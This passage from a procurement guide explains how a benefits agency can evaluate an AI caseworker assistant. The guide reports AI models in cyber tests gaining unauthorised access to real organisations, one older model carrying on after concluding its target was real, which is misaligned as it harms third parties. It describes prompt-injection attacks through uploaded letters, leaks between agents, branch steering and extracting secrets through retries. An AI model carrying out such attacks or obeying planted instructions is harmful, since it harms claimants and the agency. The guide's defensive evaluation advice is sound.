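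Human approval is an architectural check if the caseworker confirms it to the payment system from his own login. If the assistant reports the approval instead, the agency is back to trusting the assistant. Even a sound check doesn't ensure that the caseworker decides well. Willison warns that people who must constantly approve actions may start saying yes to everything, and he mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a fraudulent email when he was jet-lagged. A caseworker who sees only the assistant's summary of a case will also find it hard to notice if the summary is wrong.

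A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and networks a piece of software can reach. Suppliers often use the word, but it means little without a list of what the sandbox lets through. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows outgoing email, where a hidden instruction can still make the software send sensitive data in a plausible message. The benefits assistant has to send letters, so its sandbox will always have at least one opening.

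The read-only account is the clearest architectural control of the five, and a technician can test it in an afternoon. But it restricts only writing, so the assistant could still open a neighbour's file and quote it in a claimant's letter.

### A design against hidden instructions

A hidden instruction in a medical letter could still make the system misuse any rights that haven't been withdrawn. Debenedetti and colleagues proposed an architectural defence against this in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind. Their system, CaMeL, builds on an earlier design by Willison that divides the work between two models. A privileged model plans the work from the user's request alone, while a quarantined model reads the documents but has no tools.

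In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program, and conventional software called an interpreter runs it step by step. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, it checks these labels against rules the organisation has set.

Suppose a caseworker asks the assistant to put a date from a claimant's medical letter into a draft decision and post a copy to the claimant. The privileged model plans these steps before the letter is opened. If the letter contains a hidden instruction to mark the claim as approved, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot approve anything. The instruction also cannot add an approval step to the plan, because the plan is already finished.

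The hidden text could still make the quarantined model return false information, which was the weakness of Willison's design. If the plan took the claimant's address from the letter, an attacker could have the decision sent to a different address. CaMeL's labels let the interpreter refuse any address that came from an uploaded document. A false date would probably get through, because the date is supposed to come from the letter.

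These restrictions make assistants less useful. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss in systems where one AI agent delegates work to others and CaMeL protects each agent. It tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because CaMeL fixes the plan in advance. An ordinary agent that discovers a missing record can add a step to look for it, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the paths already in its plan.

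On a separate benchmark with 949 attack cases per model, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than immunity to stronger ones. One of the researchers also co-wrote the original CaMeL paper.

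They ran CaMeL without any rules on the use of data. Such rules would have reduced the number of tasks it completed. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) tested CaMeL with such rules on simulated banking tasks. It blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 task runs, about half as many as without the rules. The paper presents a competing design, which completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with the rules by letting a plan explicitly mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted.

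The loss also depends on how predictable the work is. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. These agents' plans needed about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five in the simpler text-based tasks, and the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An agency with set procedures might lose less, but it would have to measure the loss on its own cases.

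### How architectural claims fail

An architectural restriction can work as designed and still fail to prevent the harm it was meant to prevent. Suppose the agency's payment system automatically stops paying anyone whose record says "no reply". An assistant with no permission to suspend payments could then stop one by changing a record to "no reply". The claimant would not be paid, even though Bidder B's claim would still be true.

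Peters-Gill and colleagues found a gap of this kind between agents. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent included a summary of the database in its request to a second agent, which sends notifications. The second agent treated the whole request as an instruction from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers closed the gap by passing instructions and data between agents through separate channels. This stopped all the attacks in their benchmark but lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average in the maintenance tests. An agency that connects two products, each with a sound architectural claim, therefore also needs evidence about the connection.

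Garby and colleagues found weaknesses in CaMeL. The interpreter tracks data carefully, but it runs inside an ordinary loop that restarts failed runs, and an attacker could use the restarts to extract a secret a little at a time. In one test, the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the rules on data switched off, the privileged model wrote a plan that could carry out whatever the file asked for, which gave control back to whoever had written the file.

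Misconfiguration is more mundane and probably more common. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests of its models' hacking skills in environments that were supposed to have no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, the environments were connected to the internet, and neither company knew. Models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it searched its records after OpenAI made a similar disclosure. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

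The prompt had told the models that they had no internet access, but the connection was open. This false information led the models to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Their behaviour was an unreliable backup safeguard, since one model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while an older one carried on. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents, and this is the company's account of its own failure.

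Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the logs during them, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The fault showed so rarely in the results that someone reading a sample of the test runs would very likely have missed it, but trying to connect to the internet from the test machine could have exposed it before the first run. Whenever a supplier describes an environment as sealed, the benefits agency should ask for a dated record of such a connection test, and it should repeat the test after every change of settings.

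Permitted actions can also combine into a harmful one. The right to read case files and the right to send letters together amount to the ability to disclose anyone's file to anyone. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out that CaMeL's rules examine one action at a time, so a rule about the order of events or the whole task is hard to express. Their extension checks the complete plan before any tool runs. One of their examples is a rule that nobody may cut a computer off from a network without approval. For the benefits agency, a rule of the same form would be:

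Always (suspended(payment) ⇒ approved(payment))

If any path through the plan leads to a suspension without an approval, the checker rejects the plan and returns the path so that the model can repair the plan. Because the checker simplifies loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

An attacker may also exploit a choice that the plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Their screen-using agent had a standard step for dismissing cookie notices, and a fake notice inside an advertisement could send it to a malicious website. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defence that limits what each branch may do. The defence stopped every such attack in the researchers' own tests and kept 97% of the agent's usefulness on ordinary tasks.

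Finally, the harm may be in the output. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) states that its controls cover what an agent may do, not the content of the model's output. If the benefits assistant writes the wrong appeal deadline in a letter, the claimant may lose the right to appeal even though the assistant acted within its permissions. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw a version of this problem without any attacker. When an agent couldn't find data for the period requested, it sometimes returned data for a nearby period, and the rest of the plan continued as normal.

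Some attacks work in the same way. The competing design by Garby and colleagues failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task where the user asked the agent to make whatever payment a file specified. The attacker had replaced the file with his own payment request. The agent did what the user had asked, and a rule about sources could have stopped the payment only by blocking the whole task.

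### Where each kind of claim is stronger

Architectural limits are most valuable when a harm is serious and easy to define. The payment system will refuse Bidder B's assistant whatever a claimant's letter contains, even a trick that nobody has invented yet. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) takes the strict view that probable compliance is not compliance. That seems reasonable for a right the assistant can do without, because withholding it adds little work. If caseworkers carried out 800 suspensions a month themselves, at two minutes each, it would take about 27 hours of staff time.

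For now, the case for relying on the model alone is weak wherever an attacker can keep trying. *From Craft to Constitution* describes and rejects the opposing view, that a sufficiently advanced model could enforce its own limits and make outside controls unnecessary. GPT-5.5's clean record without CaMeL lends this view some support, and an agency that used such a model might lose more from uncompleted tasks than from attacks. But some of Gray Swan's repeated attacks still succeeded against the newer GPT-6 Astra. Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that the restrictions tend to hinder models less as the models improve, so better models reduce the drawbacks of architectural limits as well as the need for them.

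An architectural limit can only cover a harm that somebody has managed to write as a rule. A payment system can enforce a rule that every suspension needs a caseworker's sign-off, but not a rule against letters that a frightened claimant will misunderstand or recommendations that give too little weight to a doctor's opinion. Only behavioural evidence, which is statistical, covers judgement and quality of this kind.

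*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) recommends the old security principle of least privilege, under which a system has only the rights its task requires. Following this principle also makes behavioural testing easier. Once the assistant's account can't suspend payments, and a technician has confirmed that the assistant has no other way to do so, the agency no longer has to search thousands of test cases for a very rare unapproved suspension. It can use those cases to measure how often the assistant recommends the wrong thing and how often its caseworkers agree.

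## How can a buyer find out what the system can do?

A buyer who asks what a system can do may be asking about its performance or its reach. Performance is how well it does its task, such as working out which payments the benefits agency should suspend. Reach is the data, accounts and actions available to it. An assistant's reach doesn't depend on how well it performs, so a poor one may have permission to stop every payment. Performance tests reveal little about reach, since an assistant may never use some of its permissions during a test. The agency therefore needs to test the assistant's work and separately list what it has permission to access and do.

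### Why common methods miss the outcome

Ho and colleagues classify evaluation methods by when evaluators use them, whether they can show that the system caused a result, how long a period they cover, and how wide a range of effects they examine. The first four methods in the table are common in AI. The other three come from older US law on public programmes and purchasing.

| Method | Stage | Shows cause? | Time span | Scope |
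|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Before deployment | No | Short | Narrow |
| Red-teaming | Before deployment | No | Short | Medium |
| Impact assessment | Before development | No | Medium | Broad |
| Audit | After deployment | No | Long | Broad |
| Pilot tests and randomised trials | During rollout | Yes | Medium | Broad |
| Quality assurance | After deployment | No | Long | Medium |
| Performance measurement | After deployment | No | Long | Medium |

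An impact assessment sets out a system's purpose, expected benefits and risks. Quality assurance means regularly checking the system's output against a set standard, and performance measurement means tracking indicators against the organisation's goals.

Ho and colleagues argue that the four common methods don't measure system-level outcomes. A benchmark may show that a hospital's AI tool identifies the right patients for a treatment, and an audit may confirm that the tool works as intended. Neither shows that patients get better or go home sooner, which also depends on whether doctors follow the tool's advice and how it fits into their work. Ho and colleagues say that these methods tend to examine single components, although they rate audits and impact assessments as broad in their own table. Their stronger point is that none of the four methods has a control group, so none can show what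 would have happened without the system.

The table puts pilots and randomised trials in the same row, but a pilot can show that the system caused a change only if it also has a control group. Ho and colleagues recommend performance measurement for every AI project and reserve pilots and trials for high-stakes ones. The benefits assistant is clearly high-stakes. The agency can work up to a trial in stages, starting with tests that put no claimant at risk.

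### A test on past cases

The agency can begin by drawing a sample of closed cases, restoring each file to its state on the day of the original decision, and running the assembled assistant on it. Restoring the files is tedious but necessary, because a file that still contains the claimant's successful appeal would show the assistant the answer. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to reproduce the live system's tools, filters and memory, and to isolate the test so that it can't change live records.

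The sample should include enough of each kind of case. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with Colorado's labour department of an AI tool that drafts the questions officials send to claimants and employers when the facts of an unemployment claim are unclear. The researchers balanced their sample by characteristics such as the claimant's preferred language and whether the employer had replied, and left out claims that the participating officials had handled before. The benefits agency could include extra files with conflicting records and then weight the results by how common such files are.

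The original decisions are a poor standard for judging the assistant's proposals, because caseworkers make mistakes too. Two experienced caseworkers could decide each case again without seeing the original decision or the assistant's proposal. If each spends ten minutes per file, 1,000 files would take about 333 hours in total, and paying for that time is likely to be the main cost of the test.

The agency also has to choose its measures carefully. The Open Contracting Partnership warns that non-experts sometimes confuse accuracy with precision. Suppose suspension is right in 20 of the 1,000 cases, and the assistant recommends 25 suspensions, of which 15 are right:

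- Its accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, is 98.5%.
- Its precision, the share of its recommended suspensions that are right, is 60%.
- Its recall, the share of justified suspensions that it finds, is 75%.

An assistant that never recommended a suspension would be 98% accurate, so the agency would learn almost nothing from a bidder's accuracy figure. Public bodies do choose unhelpful measures. Ho and colleagues found that the US Department of Homeland Security reported beating its target on every measure for a system that picks out suspicious travellers and cargo. The measures included uptime and the value of drugs seized, but not accuracy or false alarms.

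Sampling error also matters. If the 1,000 cases are a random sample, ten wrongly recommended suspensions are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 1.8%, or about 200 to 720 of the agency's 40,000 monthly cases.

Singapore AISI suggests two ways to set a pass mark. For some failures, a single case is unacceptable, and the supplier has to fix the cause before a retest. The agency might apply this rule to any recommendation to stop a payment over a missing document that is actually in the file. For other failures, the agency can compare the assistant with its own caseworkers. The guide also recommends checking whether an agent did what it claims to have done, which would catch an assistant that reports sending a letter it never sent.

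### Shadow running

A test on past cases shows how the assistant would have handled last year's work. In shadow running, the assistant works on current cases alongside the staff, but its proposals go into a log, not to the payment system. Caseworkers don't see the proposals and decide as usual.

A month of shadow running would show whether the assistant can handle half-complete files, new benefit rules, slow connections and the Monday morning rush. The supplier can't have tuned the assistant to these cases, because they did not exist when it built the product. If the assistant and the caseworkers disagreed on 3% of 40,000 cases, reviewers would have 1,200 files to examine, which would take 200 hours at ten minutes each. They should also check a sample of cases where the two agreed, since both may be wrong. The agency would have to pay for the processing and confirm that it may lawfully send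 the supplier real claimants' data.

During shadow running, caseworkers never see the assistant's proposals, so the assistant can't cause a wrong decision on a claim. But the agency still doesn't know how caseworkers would respond to the proposals.

### A limited pilot

In a pilot, a small group of caseworkers gets access to the assistant for real cases. This can show whether they use it, how often they correct it, and which problems lead to complaints.

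Nava, a company that builds technology for public services, piloted a chatbot that answers caseworkers' questions about benefit rules. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes the 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot. They entered an average of 14 prompts each, about one a week, and use declined over time.

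The chatbot had looked much more useful in a separate randomised trial, in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical questions. Showing them the chatbot's responses improved their accuracy by an estimated 40% on average. A tool can only help that much if people consult it. Nava built the chatbot and its staff co-wrote the evaluation, which is a reason for some caution about the 40% estimate. The finding of low use is more credible because it doesn't favour the company.

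A pilot also exposes real people to mistakes. If one office handled 2,000 cases a month and the assistant wrongly recommended suspension in 1% of them, up to 20 claimants a month could lose a payment. Before starting, the agency should arrange a quick way to restore payments. It should also avoid relying on staff who volunteer, since they may be keener on the assistant or better with computers than their colleagues.

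### A randomised trial

If errors fall during a pilot, the cause may be the assistant, simpler cases or extra attention from managers. A randomised trial deals with this by choosing at random which cases or caseworkers get the assistant.

The Colorado test was a randomised trial on past claims. Eight adjudicators each received ten claims a week and alternated between weeks with and without the tool, starting with one or the other at random. They produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers compared pairs of drafts for the same claim without knowing whether the adjudicators had used the tool.

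The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, a difference well within what chance could produce, and the reviewers had no clear preference for the drafts written with it. A satisfaction survey alone would still have supported buying the tool, because all eight adjudicators called it useful and half believed it saved them time.

Comparing the tool's drafts with past work would have been just as misleading. In 54% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions that adjudicators had originally sent, and in 31% they preferred the original questions. But reviewers also preferred the questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool during the trial to the original ones, by 56% to 26%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the adjudicators in the trial may have been unusually skilled, had no backlog to clear, or taken more care because they were in a study.

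The trial was too limited to show that AI assistance is useless in benefits work. It involved eight people, whom managers had helped to choose, and used a small version of Meta's Llama 3 model that the researchers could run inside the state's own systems. A current model might well do better. Two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested new topics did write better questions with it, but two people are too few to support more than a guess.

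Serious errors are rare, so a trial that measures them has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in an error rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs approximately this many cases:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose caseworkers without the assistant wrongly suspend payments in 0.4% of cases, and the agency hopes the assistant will halve that rate. The formula gives about 11,700 cases per group, so the trial would need more than half of a month's cases. If the agency assigned whole caseworkers rather than single cases to each group, it would need more cases, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. It would have to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per caseworker and ρ measures how alike each caseworker's results are. With 200 cases per caseworker and a ρ of only 0.005,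 the trial would need twice as many cases.

Researchers can learn more from a small trial if they first measure each participant's skill. In *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025), staff completed one task without AI and were then randomly assigned to do the next with or without it. Two people scored each document against the same criteria.

A trial can also take years if the outcome is slow to appear or cases are few. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports on a trial of AI-based refugee placement in Switzerland that took from January 2020 to June 2023 to enrol about 2,050 cases. The benefits agency has far more cases and could count wrongful suspensions within weeks, although appeals would take longer.

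If the agency already plans to run a pilot, it could turn it into a trial at little extra cost by choosing participants at random and recording the same outcomes for everyone else. Ho and colleagues also suggest combining quality assurance with random hold-out sets. After adoption, the agency could keep processing a small random share of cases without the assistant to check whether the assistant's benefit fades.

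### Who judges the output

All of these tests need people to judge the results, and users and experts may judge differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) examined both kinds of judgement in the pilot of its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). It tested seven applications from five organisations. The tasks were planning meals, planning trips, and discussing a television series without revealing the plot, which stood in for protecting confidential information. NIST used 51 red-teamers, 19 field testers who used the applications normally, and fixed sets of prompts. Seven annotators then made 1,582 assessments of 508 conversations.

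NIST converted the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10. For one television application, the score was 5.00 based on field testers' answers and 3.58 based on annotators' answers. For a travel application, the annotators found more risk (3.52) than the red-teamers (2.24). Ho and colleagues take this as evidence that neither technical evaluation nor user feedback is enough on its own.

A buyer would learn more from the separate answers behind the television result than from the totals. Field testers scored the application 5.00 on helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction, but 0.0 on whether it had revealed spoilers, so they were mostly complaining about its usefulness rather than spoilers. The summary scores also appear to use different kinds of average. The field testers' 5.00 is the median of their five answers, while the annotators' 3.58 matches the mean of their items. The mean of the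 field testers' answers would be 3.33, slightly below the annotators' score.

The choice of test made a larger difference for one meal-planning application, which scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts and 2.80 in field testing. The fixed prompts included awkward requests that ordinary users might seldom make, such as for burgers as raw as possible. The benefits agency has a similar reason to test the system on both deliberately difficult files and ordinary casework.

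Ho and colleagues saw no public evidence that NIST was continuing with ARIA, but NIST has since listed a planning manual for evaluations of this kind. NIST has also drafted a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own tests. The method may still change, as the comment period ends on 6 October 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

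An agency without testing staff can hire specialists. Singapore tried this in its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025. According to IMDA, the pilot paired 16 specialist testers with 17 organisations that were using generative AI. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* explains that the testers tested the real application rather than the underlying model. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that the organisers concluded human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Outside testers would therefore still need time from the benefits agency's caseworkers, who know which mistakes matter. The pilot's successor, the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, has matched organisations with testers since July 2025.

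The pilot also contributed to a set of voluntary testing guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* lists the four risks the guidelines first covered: invented content, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to attack. Excessive access was not a separate item, so the agency has to check for it another way.

### An inventory of reach

To find out what the assistant can reach, the agency should first ask the supplier for a complete list covering four things:

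- **Tools:** every function the assistant can call, and what each one can change
- **Credentials:** every account, password and digital key it uses, who issued it and when it expires
- **Data:** every collection of files it can read or alter, and how many records each contains
- **Limits:** how much it can spend, and how many actions it can take in an hour

This list shows only what the supplier believes or intends, so the agency's technicians then compare it with the live configuration. They can export each account's rights from the case, letter and payment systems, including rights inherited from groups. The supplier can provide a copy of a complete request that its live software sent to the model. The request normally includes the tools the model can use. Some tool connections download their list of functions from another server when they start, so the technicians should repeat the comparison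 regularly, even if the supplier hasn't released a new version.

The agency's comparison might look like this, with invented findings:

| Item | Supplier's list | Live configuration | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case files | Reads open cases | Can also read 15 years of closed cases | Remove access to closed cases |
| Letters | Creates drafts | Can create and post letters | Require a caseworker to post them |
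| Payments | Suspends one payment at a time | Accepts lists of any length | Disable lists |
| Credentials | One account | A second key, left over from the demonstration | Cancel the key |
| Model charges | Monthly limit | Warning email, but no limit | Set a limit with the host |

The technicians should then carry out each permitted action once from the assistant's own account, using a made-up claimant, and check that each action appears in the log. This confirms that the rights listed in the inventory work. Finding out whether the assistant can do anything else requires a different test.

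Limits on speed are especially important. If the payment system accepted five suspensions a second, a faulty assistant could stop 18,000 payments in an hour and all 40,000 in less than two and a quarter hours. The agency normally suspends 800 payments a month, or about five per working hour. A cap of 20 an hour would leave room for busy days and greatly reduce the damage from a fault that nobody noticed for several hours.

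The agency should make the inventory before the performance tests and check that the test copy has the same access as the live system. Suppliers often have good reason to give a test copy less access. But if only the live assistant can search closed cases, it may draw on outdated medical letters that never came up in the test. The error rate the agency measured would then not apply to the live system.

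## How can a buyer find out what the system cannot do?

One successful attempt proves that the assistant can suspend a payment, but one failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because a different file, wording or account might have worked. Testers cannot try every possibility. The agency still needs claims about what the assistant cannot do, because it most fears outcomes that should never happen.

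### What "no failures found" leaves out

Suppose a bidder reports that its testers found no unapproved suspensions. To interpret this, the agency has to know how many cases they ran, where the cases came from and how hard they looked for failures. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial reports no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine the results of medical studies, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied and for how long.

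A system's measured error rate can change several-fold depending on the inputs used in the test. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models on 200 questions under six conditions. When the models had no documents to consult, 12.0% of their answers on average were high-risk errors. With clean, relevant evidence, the rate fell to 2.6%, but the study treats such evidence as an ideal that real deployments can't offer. A supplier's assistant tested on tidy, complete case files could likewise look better than it would in use.

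The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) used three definitions, from harmful answers alone to a broad one that added gibberish and failures to refuse. One model produced gibberish in 6.10% of its answers. Another produced almost none but failed to refuse in 14.14%, so the comparison between them changed with the definition. The benefits agency should settle its own definition before the test, including whether to count a suspension that the assistant attempted but the payment system blocked.

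Even the number of tests is easy to get wrong, because only some tests give a system the chance to fail. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that controls AI agents, reports on a checker that examined 271 deliberately altered items and accepted none of the 209 defective ones. An earlier version of the paper used all 271 items to calculate an upper limit of 1.4% on the rate of wrong acceptances. But the other 62 items had nothing wrong with them, so the checker could not have wrongly accepted them. After an outside review found the mistake, the limit rose to 1.8%.

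### The rule of three

A clean result sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and the agency can work it out in a few lines. Let p be the chance of failure in each test. If the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so the agency can look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

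Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The exact limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives for small medical trials, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 1,000 tests it comes to 0.299%, so the approximation is good enough for the agency. (*Bounded Loops* used a more cautious formula, which is why its limit for 209 items was 1.8% and not 1.4%.)

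| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures still possible in 40,000 monthly cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 120 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 12 |
| 120,000 | 0.0025% | 1 |

A bidder with 1,000 clean tests has good evidence that its assistant fails in fewer than one case in a hundred. But the result is compatible with as many as 120 failures a month. To lower that limit to one a month, the agency would need 120,000 clean tests, as many cases as it handles in three months. A program could check all of them for unapproved suspensions by comparing two sets of records. If two caseworkers each had to spend ten minutes judging every recommendation, the work would take 40,000 hours.

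The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. Drug regulators rely on the rule for side effects that didn't appear in trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. If a small test leaves a high bound, the agency should run more tests or find another kind of evidence rather than reject the product for that reason alone.

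The buyer can also choose more informative tests. In the earlier example, the assistant recommended suspension in 25 of 1,000 cases, which would be 1,000 recommendations a month. If an unapproved suspension can happen only where the assistant recommends one, the other 975 tests provide almost no evidence about this failure. A thousand clean tests on cases where the assistant recommends suspension would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.3% of such cases, or three a month. But the assumption might be wrong, because a hidden instruction might trigger a suspension in a case where nobody would have considered one.

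### When the rule breaks down

The rule applies only if the test cases are a random sample of the agency's own cases. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 tests without a failure involved conflicting records. The upper bound on the failure rate for cases of that kind is 3%. If they make up 30% of the agency's work, as in the earlier example, they could produce up to 360 failures a month, three times the figure for the whole caseload.

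It also assumes the tests are independent. Running ten files 100 times each produces 1,000 results, but those results are weak evidence about an eleventh file. Finally, it assumes the system stays the same, so a new model version resets n to zero unless the agency has good reason to think the change doesn't matter.

The bound also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they notice only a share d of failures, the chance of recording one in each test is p · d, and the bound becomes 3/(n · d). If reviewers catch half of the failures, 1,000 clean tests would be consistent with up to 240 failures a month.

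The rule doesn't apply to an attacker, because he doesn't choose his inputs at random. If one odd phrase in a medical letter makes the assistant misbehave, random testing will probably miss it, but a fraudster who finds it can use it every time. Even without such a phrase, a fraudster with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt has a 95% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, which is the agency's own calculation in reverse. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves the general result but cautions that a constant chance per attempt is a modelling assumption. Real attackers learn from failed attempts, so their chances may improve.

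Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite test can limit the harm from an attacker who leaves the system alone until its approval is final and keeps access afterwards. Monitoring after approval helped in the paper's simulations. When a monitor could end a run, violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 planned tasks, partly because the monitor prevented many of the tasks from taking place.

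### Removing the permission

The agency can avoid much of this difficulty by removing the permission that makes the harm possible, since it then needs no sample of files. *Safety Does Not Compose* makes a similar exception to its own result for guardrails that follow a fixed rule, because they block the same input on every retry.

The agency still has to verify that the permission is gone:

1. **Inspect the configuration.** A technician checks the account's exported rights for any that could stop a payment.
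2. **Attempt the action.** Using the assistant's credentials, the technician tries to suspend a made-up claimant's payment. She then sends the same request from a caseworker's account, where it should succeed. Without this comparison, a typing error in the request could look like a refusal.
3. **Check the logs.** The payment system's log should show the refused request and give lack of permission as the reason. The technician also searches for any earlier change to a payment by the assistant's account, which could reveal a route that nobody had listed.

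The number of attempts needed depends on how many routes there are into the payment system. There might be two sets of credentials (the assistant's account and the key left over from the demonstration), four ways to submit a change, and three kinds of change that stop a payment. Trying every combination would take 24 attempts, compared with 120,000 tests without a failure to support a weaker conclusion.

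The conclusion applies only to the routes on the technician's list and the settings on that day. A script can repeat the 24 attempts in minutes whenever the settings change. Even companies with many security engineers find gaps. OpenAI tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions in August 2026 after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

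### Attacking the whole system

The agency can hire people to attack the assembled assistant and look for routes missing from the agency's list. This is red-teaming, but with a different target from the developer's exercises. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that testers of a language model look for harmful text, while testers of an agent look for harmful actions. An agent that replies politely while sending a confidential file to an outsider would pass a test that checked only its text.

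*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends mapping the interactions among the agents, people and other software to find faults in the connections between components. At the benefits agency, testers could put a hidden instruction in an uploaded letter and follow it through the summary, the case notes and a draft that another caseworker opens two days later. Testing any one of these steps alone might reveal nothing wrong.

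The testers work on a copy of the system, and the agency should define success for them by outcome, such as a stopped payment or a letter that includes a stranger's file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds the rule that if the testers succeed and the system's records don't show how, the gap in the records is a second finding. Automated tools can run many of the attacks. They usually pair an attacking model with a judge model that decides whether each attack worked, so the agency should check that the judge model is given both the assistant's actions and its replies.

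When such an exercise finds no failures, the result is hard to compare with results from other exercises. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) cites a finding that red-teaming of generative AI is fragmented and has no standard methods. The report to the agency should therefore describe the testers' skills, hours and access, the number of attempts they made, and whether they could change their approach after a failed attempt. It should also list the risks the agency has decided to accept.

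If testers fail in all 600 attempts, the agency can't use the rule of three to conclude that attacks succeed less than 0.5% of the time, because the testers picked those attacks and a fraudster will pick others. It can conclude that people with similar skills, time and access would probably have trouble, which is useful to know about opportunistic fraud but much less reassuring about an organised gang.

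### A table of prohibited outcomes

The agency can now list the outcomes it wants to rule out and record the support for each. The findings in this example are invented.

| Prohibited outcome | What prevents it | Type of claim | Evidence | Who checked it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant suspends a payment | Its account has no right to stop payments | Architectural | Exported rights, 24 refused attempts, payment log | Agency technicians | A caseworker approves a wrong suspension |
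| The assistant opens an unrelated file | The case system gives it only the file the caseworker has open | Architectural | 50 refused requests for other files | Outside testers | It misuses details from the open file |
| A letter goes to a fraudster's address | The letter system takes the address from a record the assistant can't edit | Architectural | Refused edits, test letters | Agency technicians | A fraudster persuades a caseworker to change the record |
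| Hidden text changes a recommendation | A filter checks uploaded documents | Behavioural | 600 failed attacks over two weeks | Outside testers | A better attack succeeds |
| A letter misleads a claimant about an appeal | No permission setting; a caseworker reads each letter | Behavioural | 1,000 letters, none seriously misleading | Two experienced caseworkers | Up to 0.3% of letters mislead, or more if reviewers missed some |

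Suppliers are more likely to leave out the last column than any other, and the agency should refuse a table in which it is empty.

No permission setting can prevent the misleading letter, because writing letters is the assistant's job. But the agency can give parts of the task to ordinary software, which could calculate the appeal deadline and insert it in a field that the assistant can't edit. The claim about the date would then rest on the system's architecture. A letter with the right date could still leave a claimant thinking that an appeal would be pointless. To catch this, the agency has to rely on reviewers, complaints and perhaps a trial in which claimants read the letters and explain what they would do next.

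### Joining the evidence in an assurance case

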